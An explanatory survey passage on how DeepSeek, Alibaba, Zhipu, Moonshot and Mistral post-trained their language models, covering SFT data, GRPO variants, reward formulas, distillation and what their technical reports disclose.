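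The published figures for R1-Zero's training data do not match. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. But its table of reinforcement-learning data lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one in the table, or DeepSeek may count steps or passes differently. The prompts or the training code would show which explanation is correct.

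### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and it did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from V3's base model.

R1's training began with SFT on a few thousand cold-start examples, which are worked solutions that show the model how to present its reasoning. To make these, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek did this largely for commercial reasons, since users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero as a result. DeepSeek warns that this may lead people to trust the model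 too much, and says that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering.

Next came reinforcement learning with an additional language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the right language, so it is 0.9 if 90 of 100 words are. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language mixing grew worse during training without the reward. With it, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward despite this loss because it made the output more readable.

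DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10 for this stage. The lower limit becomes −9 and never applies, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The upper limit applies only once a response is 11 times as likely as before. DeepSeek calls this setting crucial but gives no value for R1-Zero. It says a low limit discards the training signal from many tokens, which suggests that the limit applies to each token. The published formula, however, compares the probabilities of whole responses. If every token in a response of 10,000 tokens became 0.1% more likely, the whole response would become about 22,000 times as likely. Another team would have to guess which version DeepSeek's code uses.

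The model from this reinforcement learning stage then wrote solutions for a second round of SFT. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to keep only the correct ones, with V3 judging those that simple rules could not check. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from V3's SFT data. The exact total was 804,745, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original V3 base model on these examples, so R1 inherited the results of the earlier reinforcement learning through the earlier model's text rather than its weights.

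The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards. DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps. When it trained for longer with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses to train its helpfulness reward model. It used V3 to judge each pair, whereas Meta employed annotators for this task. V3 made each comparison four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

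Guo and colleagues give scores after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First reinforcement learning | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
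| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored far lower in mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the lower math scores to the small number of cold-start examples. Later stages recovered the loss on AIME but not on CNMO, where R1-Zero scores more than nine points higher than the final R1. DeepSeek reports no run that skipped the cold start but kept the other stages, so the results don't show whether R1 would have been stronger without it.

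R1's jump on ArenaHard in the last stage may also overstate how much more helpful users would find the model. V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the pairs for the helpfulness model, so R1 trained towards something close to the benchmark's own definition of a good response.

### What peer review added

Before peer review, the January preprint described the order of R1's stages, R1-Zero's two rewards and the approximate size of the SFT data. It also discussed two failed approaches: rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of partial solutions.

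The refereed version of the R1 paper added most of the numbers another team would need, including learning rates, group sizes, the number of reinforcement-learning prompts and the scores of the intermediate models. Its supplement also disclosed for the first time that R1 had cost about $294,000 to train, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.

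The $294,000 figure covers 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1, at an assumed $2 an hour. It excludes the roughly $5.6 million for V3, on whose base model R1 depends, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other processors. Even so, it shows how much more computing a reasoning model needs after pretraining. R1's 147,000 GPU hours equal about 5% of V3's total, compared with 0.2% for V3's own post-training.

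DeepSeek's V3 report, which did not go through a journal, offers another comparison:

| Item | V3 report | R1 paper after review |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 1.5 million examples | 804,745 examples, with counts and average lengths for five domains |
| SFT settings | Learning rate and number of passes | The same, plus batch size |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | Names of some domains | Counts for five types |
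| Reinforcement-learning settings | None | Learning rate, KL weight, group size, temperature and steps |
| Data for the reward model | A description | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness, and the judge's prompt |
| Scores by stage | None | Five models on 21 tests |
| GPU hours | One figure for all post-training | Separate figures for R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 |
| Full datasets and training code | Withheld | Withheld |

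The two versions of the R1 paper come close to a natural experiment, because the company and the model stayed the same while the demands on the report changed. But this is a single case. Other developers released reasoning models in the eight months between the versions, so DeepSeek may have had less to lose from disclosure. DeepSeek also volunteered for review, which a more secretive company would probably not have done. The comparison with V3 is weaker still, since reasoning was the main subject of the R1 paper and post-training was a minor part of the V3 report.

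Still, peer review probably led DeepSeek to disclose some of the detail. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, called it "a very welcome precedent", according to CGTN (2025). He argued that outsiders can hardly judge the risks of such systems unless developers share much of the process. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* quotes the view that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review.

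The supplement prints a few complete training examples and several of the prompts that DeepSeek used to create data, but it omits the full set of questions, the 804,745 responses and the training code. It also omits the exact number of cold-start examples and the full instructions for the annotators who rewrote them. Peer review was most effective at getting DeepSeek to add details that fit in a sentence or a table, but it did not make the recipe open. Even the refereed report contains numbers that readers can't reconcile, such as the unexplained count of R1-Zero's questions.

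### DeepSeek's answer about OpenAI's outputs

In response to peer review, DeepSeek also addressed the accusation that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The revised paper states that the pretraining data for V3's base model consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

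This passage covers pretraining, but the accusation was mainly about post-training. In correspondence with the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

The published recipe is consistent with that denial. R1-Zero learned from rewards, its solutions became the cold-start data, and the next model generated the 600,000 reasoning examples. The other 200,000 examples are harder to trace. Some came from V3's SFT data, for which V2.5 had generated the non-reasoning responses, so tracing them fully would also require knowing how DeepSeek trained V2.5. Readers can't verify any of this account without the data.

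### Specialists and agents in V3.2 and V4

After R1, DeepSeek extended reinforcement learning from problems with a single answer to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools such as search engines over many steps. R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each attempt was slow to evaluate.

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper from outside DeepSeek on selecting documents for language models, attributes V3.2's gains to large-scale post-training compute and a pipeline that generates many agent tasks. V3.2 can call tools both while reasoning and when answering directly. To repeat this training, another team would need the generated tasks and the software environments where the agent attempts them, as well as the prompts and rewards that R1 required.

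V4 followed in 2026 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the preview version, describes two post-training steps. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each went through SFT on data from its own domain, then GRPO with reward models designed for that domain. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to combine the specialists into one model.

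V3 had already relied on domain experts, but they passed on their skills as text. In V4, the specialists act as teachers, as Muse Spark did for Muse Glimmer. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_\theta$ and a teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Suppose the student has written "3" in answer to the train question and hesitates between " hours" and ".35", with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 1.61. Once the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to about 0.14. The student pays a heavy price for favouring a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

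A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so this sum takes a lot of computation for very large teachers. Developers often reduce the work by keeping only the most likely tokens, as Meta did when it recorded Muse Spark's top 256 for Muse Glimmer. DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the V4 report unusually explicit about the accuracy lost by leaving tokens out, and suggests that the loss may do more damage when a student learns from many specialists. The survey also lists the engineering that made the full calculation practical, such as loading each teacher's weights only when needed and storing a compact internal result from which the software can recompute the probabilities.

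The change of method makes V4 harder to reproduce than V3, because training needs the specialist models themselves, not just a file of their responses. The report's abstract lists only the V4 series checkpoints as available for download. Another team would have to train its own specialists, with its own prompts and reward models, and would therefore be distilling from different teachers.

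## Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the Chinese reports of 2026

Alibaba gives fewer details about post-training in its Qwen reports than Meta gave for Llama 3 or DeepSeek gave in the refereed R1 paper. The gaps also affect developers who train on Qwen's output. Ai2, for instance, published its full recipe for Olmo 3 Think, but it used two Qwen3 models to write the DPO responses, and Alibaba has only described how it trained those models.

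### A million examples for Qwen2.5

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers seven open-weight sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and two closed models, Turbo and Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its cloud service. Post-training began with SFT on more than a million examples. Alibaba trained on them for two epochs, lowering the learning rate from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$.

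The report gives inconsistent figures for the size of this dataset, so readers can rely on little more than the order of magnitude. The abstract gives over one million examples for SFT, the post-training section gives "millions", and the introduction gives one million across all post-training stages.

Alibaba describes how it made the data for each skill. For long responses, it took long passages from the pretraining text and generated a request that each passage could answer. For coding, it drew on question-and-answer websites and GitHub, produced examples in nearly 40 programming languages, and ran unit tests on the code. For instruction following, a model wrote each instruction together with a program to check the response, so a request for exactly three sentences might come with code that counts sentences. For less common languages, Alibaba translated instructions from widely used languages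 and checked that each new response matched the meaning of the original.

The Qwen2.5 Technical Report gives the total size of Alibaba's SFT data but not the share of each category. Logical reasoning is the only skill for which it gives a count, 70,000 new questions. Meta published the share of each category in Llama 3's SFT data but no total. Neither company's figures are enough to rebuild the mixture.

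Alibaba then scored the responses with a critic model and a system of several model judges working together, and kept only those that every scorer rated flawless. Meta tried a similar rule on Llama 3's code data and found that it removed too many hard problems and lowered benchmark scores. Alibaba doesn't mention checking for this effect.

Alibaba also tried to keep test questions out of the training data. It compared each training text with each test item to find the longest sequence of tokens that appeared in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence had at least 13 tokens and made up at least 60% of the shorter text, Alibaba removed the training text. A thorough paraphrase can get past such a filter, and outsiders later found signs of benchmark data in Qwen2.5.

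### From offline to online reinforcement learning

After SFT, Alibaba trained the model with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, a stage it calls offline reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic. Each pair consisted of a preferred response that had passed Alibaba's quality checks and a rejected one that had failed. Alibaba used human and automated review to make the pairs more reliable, then made one training pass over them.

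In the online stage, the model generated new responses during training and a reward model scored them. Alibaba used GRPO with 8 responses to each question and 2,048 responses in a batch, so each batch covered 256 questions. Each round of generation also produced 2,048 responses, which suggests that Alibaba used every response for a single update and then generated new ones with the updated model.

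Alibaba prioritized questions whose responses received widely different scores. This makes sense for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the reward model gives two responses 0.50 and 0.52, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the reward model, yet it would affect the weights as much as a gap of 0.8.

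For Qwen2.5, Alibaba trained mathematics and code on pairs of responses prepared in advance, because reward models are unreliable on such problems, and reserved online training for qualities such as helpfulness. It could have used the programs that check answers as the online reward. DeepSeek did this for R1, released a month after the Qwen2.5 report, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen3, so the division between the two stages soon went out of date.

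The report also lists six criteria for labelling the reward model's training data: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing", meaning freedom from bias about gender, race, nationality or politics. It describes each in two or three sentences, which is more than Meta disclosed about its annotators' instructions. But the criteria can conflict. A helpful response should be "engaging, educational", while a concise one should avoid excessive detail. They don't settle whether an annotator should prefer the bare answer "3 hours 35 minutes" or a longer response that teaches the method, and Alibaba doesn't rank them or give worked examples.

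People and automated systems both labelled the pairs, but Alibaba doesn't give the proportions. The prompts came from public datasets and a harder proprietary set. The responses came from Qwen checkpoints at various stages of training, some of which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Alibaba therefore probably had an earlier reward model, but the report doesn't describe one or say how many rounds of training there were.

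### Qwen3's four stages

*Qwen3 Technical Report*, which Alibaba published in May 2025, describes eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Each can reason at length before answering, which Alibaba calls thinking mode, or answer straight away. Only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models went through the full four-stage post-training.

The cold start used problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had a verified answer or test cases. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, its previous flagship assistant, to remove problems that were hard to verify and any that this model could solve without writing out its reasoning. This filter would almost certainly have removed the train question. QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and human annotators assessed the problems it kept failing. Alibaba discarded solutions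 that were wrong, were repetitive, were apparently guessed, switched languages, or had a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It also discarded any that seemed too similar to its validation problems.

Alibaba fine-tuned on only a selected part of the remaining data. It wanted to teach the pattern of reasoning and leave the rest to reinforcement learning, much as Meta kept SFT light for Llama 4. The report doesn't give the size of the full set or the selected part. It does name QwQ-32B as the model that wrote the solutions, so a 235-billion-parameter model learned its first reasoning examples from one about a seventh of its size. Readers would need the recipe for QwQ-32B to trace those examples further.

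Alibaba used GRPO for reasoning reinforcement learning, with 3,995 questions that were each paired with a verifier to check the answer. The questions had to be new to the model, as hard as possible but still learnable, and spread over many subfields. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps, which means it solved an average of 4.5 more of the 30 problems.

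DeepSeek's table for R1 lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts, 20 times as many as Alibaba used. Alibaba's result is good evidence that a small, well-chosen set can be enough, at least for a model that has already learned to reason from examples. But another team can't use the number without the questions. Alibaba chose questions that were hard for its own cold-start model but still solvable, and a different starting model would need a different set.

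The report also leaves unclear how often the model saw each question. At R1-Zero's rate of 32 questions per step, 170 steps would have covered the set about 1.4 times. Alibaba reports using a large batch and many responses per question, so the real figure is probably much higher. Unlike in Qwen2.5, it also reused responses for more than one update. The report doesn't give the batch size, the number of responses per question or the number of updates per response.

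One setting that Alibaba calls crucial is the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

If the model gives " hours" and ".35" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, and nearly every response in a group will continue in the same way, leaving GRPO little to compare. Alibaba kept the entropy steady or slowly rising and credits this with stable training, but it doesn't explain how it controlled the entropy. A team trying to repeat the run would know to monitor entropy but not how to stop it from falling.

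The next stage, thinking mode fusion, was another round of SFT that taught the model to answer without reasoning when asked. To keep this round from damaging skills the model had already learned, Alibaba had the model from the previous stage solve the cold-start problems again and used its best solutions as the reasoning half of the data. The other half covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and similar tasks. Each example in that half had a short flag in the prompt to select the mode and an empty reasoning block in the response.

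As a side effect, fusion let the model answer from incomplete reasoning, which Alibaba reports it never trained the model to do. Users can limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short, and the model then gives its answer.

General reinforcement learning, the last stage, covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. They included following instructions, keeping to a format, using tools over several turns and answering from retrieved documents. Alibaba used three kinds of reward:

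| Reward | Where the score comes from | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A program checks the output, such as its format | A general description |
| Model judge with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the response with the reference | The judge's weights, but not its prompt or the references |
| Reward model without a reference answer | A model trained on human preference data scores the response | A general description |

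The report does not list all the tasks or explain how Alibaba weighted them. Weighting matters because training on one reward can worsen performance on other tasks. DeepSeek found that longer training on R1's helpfulness reward lowered the model's programming score.

### Distillation instead of reinforcement learning

The other six Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, were distilled from the two larger models instead of going through the four stages. They first went through SFT on the larger models' responses in both modes, then through the same kind of on-policy distillation that Meta used for Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek used for V4 in 2026.

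Alibaba compared this with putting a small model through all four stages. Distillation needed only a tenth of the GPU hours and gave better results on both Pass@1 and Pass@64. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.02$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, Pass@1 is 2% but Pass@64 is 73%. Pass@64 therefore mostly measures which problems the model can solve at all.

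Distillation has a clear advantage on problems the student never solves. GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group is wrong, but a teacher provides one at every token. This may explain why distillation raised Pass@64 as well as Pass@1.

Distillation saves compute only when a teacher already exists, and both Qwen3 teachers went through two stages of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without it. Alibaba had no stronger Qwen3 model from which to distill the 235-billion-parameter one. For a company releasing a family of models, though, the result is a strong reason to run the compute-intensive pipeline on one or two models and distill the rest.

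Distillation is also the part of the Qwen3 recipe that outsiders could come closest to reproducing. Both teacher models can be downloaded under the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas DeepSeek has not listed V4's specialists for download. Another team would still have to supply its own prompts and settings.

### Procedures and counts without the data

The two Qwen reports disclose different things about post-training:

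| Item | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | Over 1 million examples, described by skill | Described, without totals |
| Preference pairs | About 150,000 for DPO | No DPO stage |
| Reinforcement-learning questions | Sources described, no count | 3,995 for reasoning, no count for general tasks |
| Labelling instructions | Six short criteria | None |
| Settings | Learning rates for SFT and DPO, batch and group size for GRPO | 170 steps for one run |
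| Questions, verifiers and preference data | Withheld | Withheld |

Qwen3's report is more specific than Qwen2.5's about the order of stages and about which models generated or judged the data, but less specific about quantities and settings. Both reports disclose least about their general data. For Qwen3's non-thinking examples, Alibaba lists the kinds of task and says it checked quality with automatically generated checklists, but doesn't say who or what wrote the responses. The same information is missing for the 200,000 non-reasoning examples in R1's data.

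Alibaba says in the Qwen3 report that it released the models "to facilitate reproducibility". The weights let others rerun the benchmarks, but to rerun the training they would need the 3,995 questions and their verifiers, which would fit in a small file.

Alibaba continued to publish reports on specialized models. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that also handles audio, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) covers one for images.

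### GLM-5 and the cost of waiting

The Chinese reports of 2026 focus most on the engineering of reinforcement learning for agents. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, in February. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use.

A model that trains on one kind of task after another can lose earlier skills. Alibaba faced this problem in thinking mode fusion and addressed it by retraining Qwen3 on text from its own earlier checkpoint. Zhipu used on-policy distillation between stages so that GLM-5 kept its reasoning ability while it learned the later tasks. DeepSeek avoided sequential training in V4 by training separate specialists and merging them at the end.

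Zhipu also rebuilt its training software so that generating responses and updating the weights no longer wait for each other. This helps because agent tasks vary greatly in length. Suppose eight processors each run one attempt, and seven attempts take 5 minutes while the last takes an hour. If training can't continue until all eight have finished, about 80% of the total processor time is idle. With asynchronous training, the seven processors that finish early can start new attempts immediately.

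In asynchronous training, some responses may come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. In GRPO, the ratio $\rho_i$ then drifts away from 1, and clipping, which hardly matters with fresh responses, starts to discard part of the training signal. Zhipu says that it developed new algorithms for asynchronous agent training. Another team would need these as well as the software, because using hardware more efficiently helps little if the model learns less from each attempt.

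### Kimi K3's nine teachers

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 without disclosing its training data or methods. In the launch post, *Kimi K3*, the company promised details of the training in a technical report. It released the 47-page report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on 27 July, along with the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Meta, by comparison, published a report on Muse Glimmer about two months after the model's launch and never wrote one for Llama 4.

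K3's post-training started with SFT. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning in three domains (general, agentic and coding), each at low, high and maximum reasoning effort. Diogenes, in the study notes *Kimi K3* (2026), counts nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort. Moonshot distilled them into one model, so K3's post-training resembles V4's, except that K3 also has separate teachers for different levels of effort.

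According to the newsletter ArXivIQ's *Kimi K3*, the student receives a reward based on the teacher's probabilities, with a limit on its size. In methods of this type, the reward for each token the student writes is usually

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher for that domain and effort. Take the student that has written "3" and gives " hours" and ".35" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Writing " hours" earns 0.68 and writing ".35" earns −3.91. The average is −1.61, which is the reverse KL divergence from the V4 example with its sign changed. DeepSeek calculated that divergence over the whole vocabulary, whereas a reward like this one estimates it from a single token. The estimate is cheaper but noisier. If the teacher gave ".35" a probability of one in a million, the reward would be about −13, and the limit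 stops one such token from dominating an update.

During post-training, Moonshot also trained K3 with most of its weights rounded to four bits, so that the rounding would reduce the model's quality less when people ran it.

K3's release includes more software than Llama's or Qwen's. Diogenes lists six engineering repositories under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, while the weights have a stricter licence. One repository contains the system that ran the agents' sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which K3 attempted its tasks. The repositories Diogenes describes don't include training tasks, so a second team could run the same type of sandbox but would have to supply its own tasks and rewards.

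K3's nine in-house teachers account for the last stage of its training but not for the origin of its SFT responses, so they don't settle where its abilities came from. The origin of those responses is the more important question for anyone who suspects that K3 learned from another company's model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests this is possible.

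### From data to infrastructure

These reports suggest that developers now emphasize algorithms and infrastructure more than data. In 2024, Alibaba presented a larger SFT dataset as one of its two main advances in post-training and trained on it with mostly published methods. *GLM-5* lists four main technical contributions, none of which is a dataset: a more efficient form of attention, the asynchronous training system, new algorithms for agents, and support for Chinese processors. Moonshot's abstract mentions "refined training and data recipes" in passing and has a full sentence on infrastructure.

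A report can change its emphasis without disclosing less about data. Moonshot's report does discuss training environments and how Moonshot generated tasks, as *Kimi K2* (2025) had done for the previous model. What counts as data has also changed. Alibaba's SFT set for Qwen2.5 consisted of prompts and responses. An agent generates its own training text by acting in an environment, so the nearest equivalent is a collection of tasks, the tools and documents each task needs, and the program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Moonshot's sandbox software can run such a collection, but outsiders would need the tasks and scoring programs to learn what Moonshot rewarded K3 for doing.

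## Mistral's open models

Mistral, a French developer, has published accounts of its post-training that range from two sentences to a detailed description of a reinforcement-learning run. The Mistral 7B paper (2023) says the assistant version was fine-tuned on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face but doesn't list them. The Mixtral paper (2024) is about as brief and says Mistral used SFT on an instruction dataset, then DPO on pairs of responses.

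*Magistral*, by Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025), describes in detail how Mistral post-trained its first two reasoning models. Mistral released the weights of the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small but not those of the larger Magistral Medium.

### Changes to GRPO

Mistral trained both models with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, with several changes. Mistral removed the KL penalty because the model moved far from the reference model anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model used compute.

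Mistral also modified GRPO to give every token in a group of responses the same weight. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token response. Training then penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Mistral instead summed the loss over all tokens in the group and divided by the group's total length.

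To calculate the advantage, Mistral subtracted the group's mean reward but did not divide by the group's standard deviation. It normalized across a much larger batch instead:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G), \qquad A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

In Mistral's version of GRPO, unlike the standard one, a group of responses whose rewards barely differ has little influence on training. Mistral compared its normalization method with normalizing by group and with not normalizing at all, and found no significant difference in test scores or response length.

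Mistral also raised the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%. Mistral used 0.26 to 0.28 for Medium and 0.3 for Small, so that rare tokens could gain more probability and the model would keep trying different approaches. It adjusted the limit by hand during Medium's training to keep the entropy stable. This detail is useful to other teams because Alibaba didn't explain how it controlled Qwen3's entropy. Mistral's formula also shows that the limit applies to each token, which was unclear from DeepSeek's.

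Finally, Mistral discarded groups in which every response earned the same reward.

### One answer through the reward formula

The reward for a response $y$ has four parts:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{language}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

A response earns 0.1 for the right format, with reasoning between the required tags and a final answer in a box (or, for programming problems, a block of code). If the format is wrong, grading stops and the total is 0. A correct answer earns another 0.9. Code counts as correct if it passes all of 20 randomly chosen tests, each with a limit of 4 seconds and 300 megabytes of memory. The response earns a further 0.1 if a language classifier labels the problem, reasoning and answer as the same language.

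The last part is a penalty for coming close to the maximum length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = -0.1 \cdot \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{n - L}{w}\right)\right)$$

where $n$ is the response's length in tokens, $L$ is the longest length that carries no penalty, and $w$ is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. The penalty reaches its full 0.1 at the maximum length, $L + w$. Mistral raised $L$ from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens while it trained Medium, but doesn't give $w$.

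Suppose $w$ is 8,000 and $L$ is 32,000, and a user asks the train question in French. One response reaches the right answer but takes an absurd 36,000 tokens. That is halfway through the penalty zone, so it loses 0.05 and ends up with 1.05. The other three responses are short:

| Response | Format | Correctness | Language | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reasoning in French, 36,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
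| Right, reasoning in English | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, reasoning in French | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Right, but no box around the answer | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The mean is 0.5625, so the advantages before batch normalization are about 0.49, 0.44, −0.36 and −0.56. Training discourages the right answer without a box more strongly than the wrong answer.

Mistral's way of calculating the advantage matters more with a reward like this than with R1-Zero's. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and one of them reasons in English, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Standard GRPO would give the English response an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. Under Mistral's method, its advantage starts at −0.075, which is small compared with the differences in groups where some answers are right. When Mistral compared normalization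 methods, it reported scores and length but not language mixing, so the results would not have shown any such benefit.

To train with the language reward, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. On translated versions of AIME 2024, Medium scored between 63.7 and 69.3, compared with 73.6 in English. Mistral suggests this gap may come from making the model reason in the user's language. But the gap was about as large before this training, so the language reward probably explains little of it.

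Rastogi and colleagues also print the system prompt used in training. It includes an instruction to be "as casual and as long as you want" in reasoning, and Mistral found that this wording raised the model's entropy.

### From 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000

Mistral started with about 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 501,000 after removing proofs, multi-part questions and anything else that a program could not check reliably. It rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself.

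Mistral next filtered the problems by difficulty. Mistral Large 2, an older model, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped those the model never solved or solved too often. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems with reinforcement learning, solely to grade difficulty better. This new model attempted each problem in the original set 16 times, and Mistral filtered the set again using those results. Filtering only once, with the weaker model, would have removed many hard problems as unsolvable.

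Mistral also removed problems where most of the grader's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, since the reference was then probably wrong. This rule also removes valid problems on which the grader consistently makes the same mistake. Only 38,000 problems, about 5% of the original set, passed all the filters.

For code, *Magistral* gives only the final count of 35,000 problems. Mistral collected contest problems with known solutions, ran every solution on every test, and dropped tests where the solutions disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed but all failed a test, Mistral assumed the test was wrong and changed its expected output. It then duplicated some problems to ask for solutions in both Python and C++, so the number of distinct problems may be well below 35,000.

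### Medium and Small

Mistral trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone, starting from its general assistant Mistral Medium 3. As the model improved, Mistral added harder problems and removed those the model always solved. Mistral also cut the batch from about 8,000 responses to 4,000 and then 2,000, because longer responses take up more memory. The model's score rose from 26.8 to 73.6 on AIME 2024 and from 29.1 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench.

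Magistral Small learned from Medium first. Mistral collected correct solutions that Medium had written during its own training, leaving out the short ones from early on and favouring harder problems. It added Medium's responses to prompts from two public collections, OpenThoughts and OpenR1, and made general instruction data 10% of the mix. After four passes through this data, Small went through reinforcement learning as well. Mistral also trained two versions of the same 24-billion-parameter model with one of these steps missing:

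| Test | SFT on Medium's traces | Reinforcement learning only | Both (Magistral Small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |

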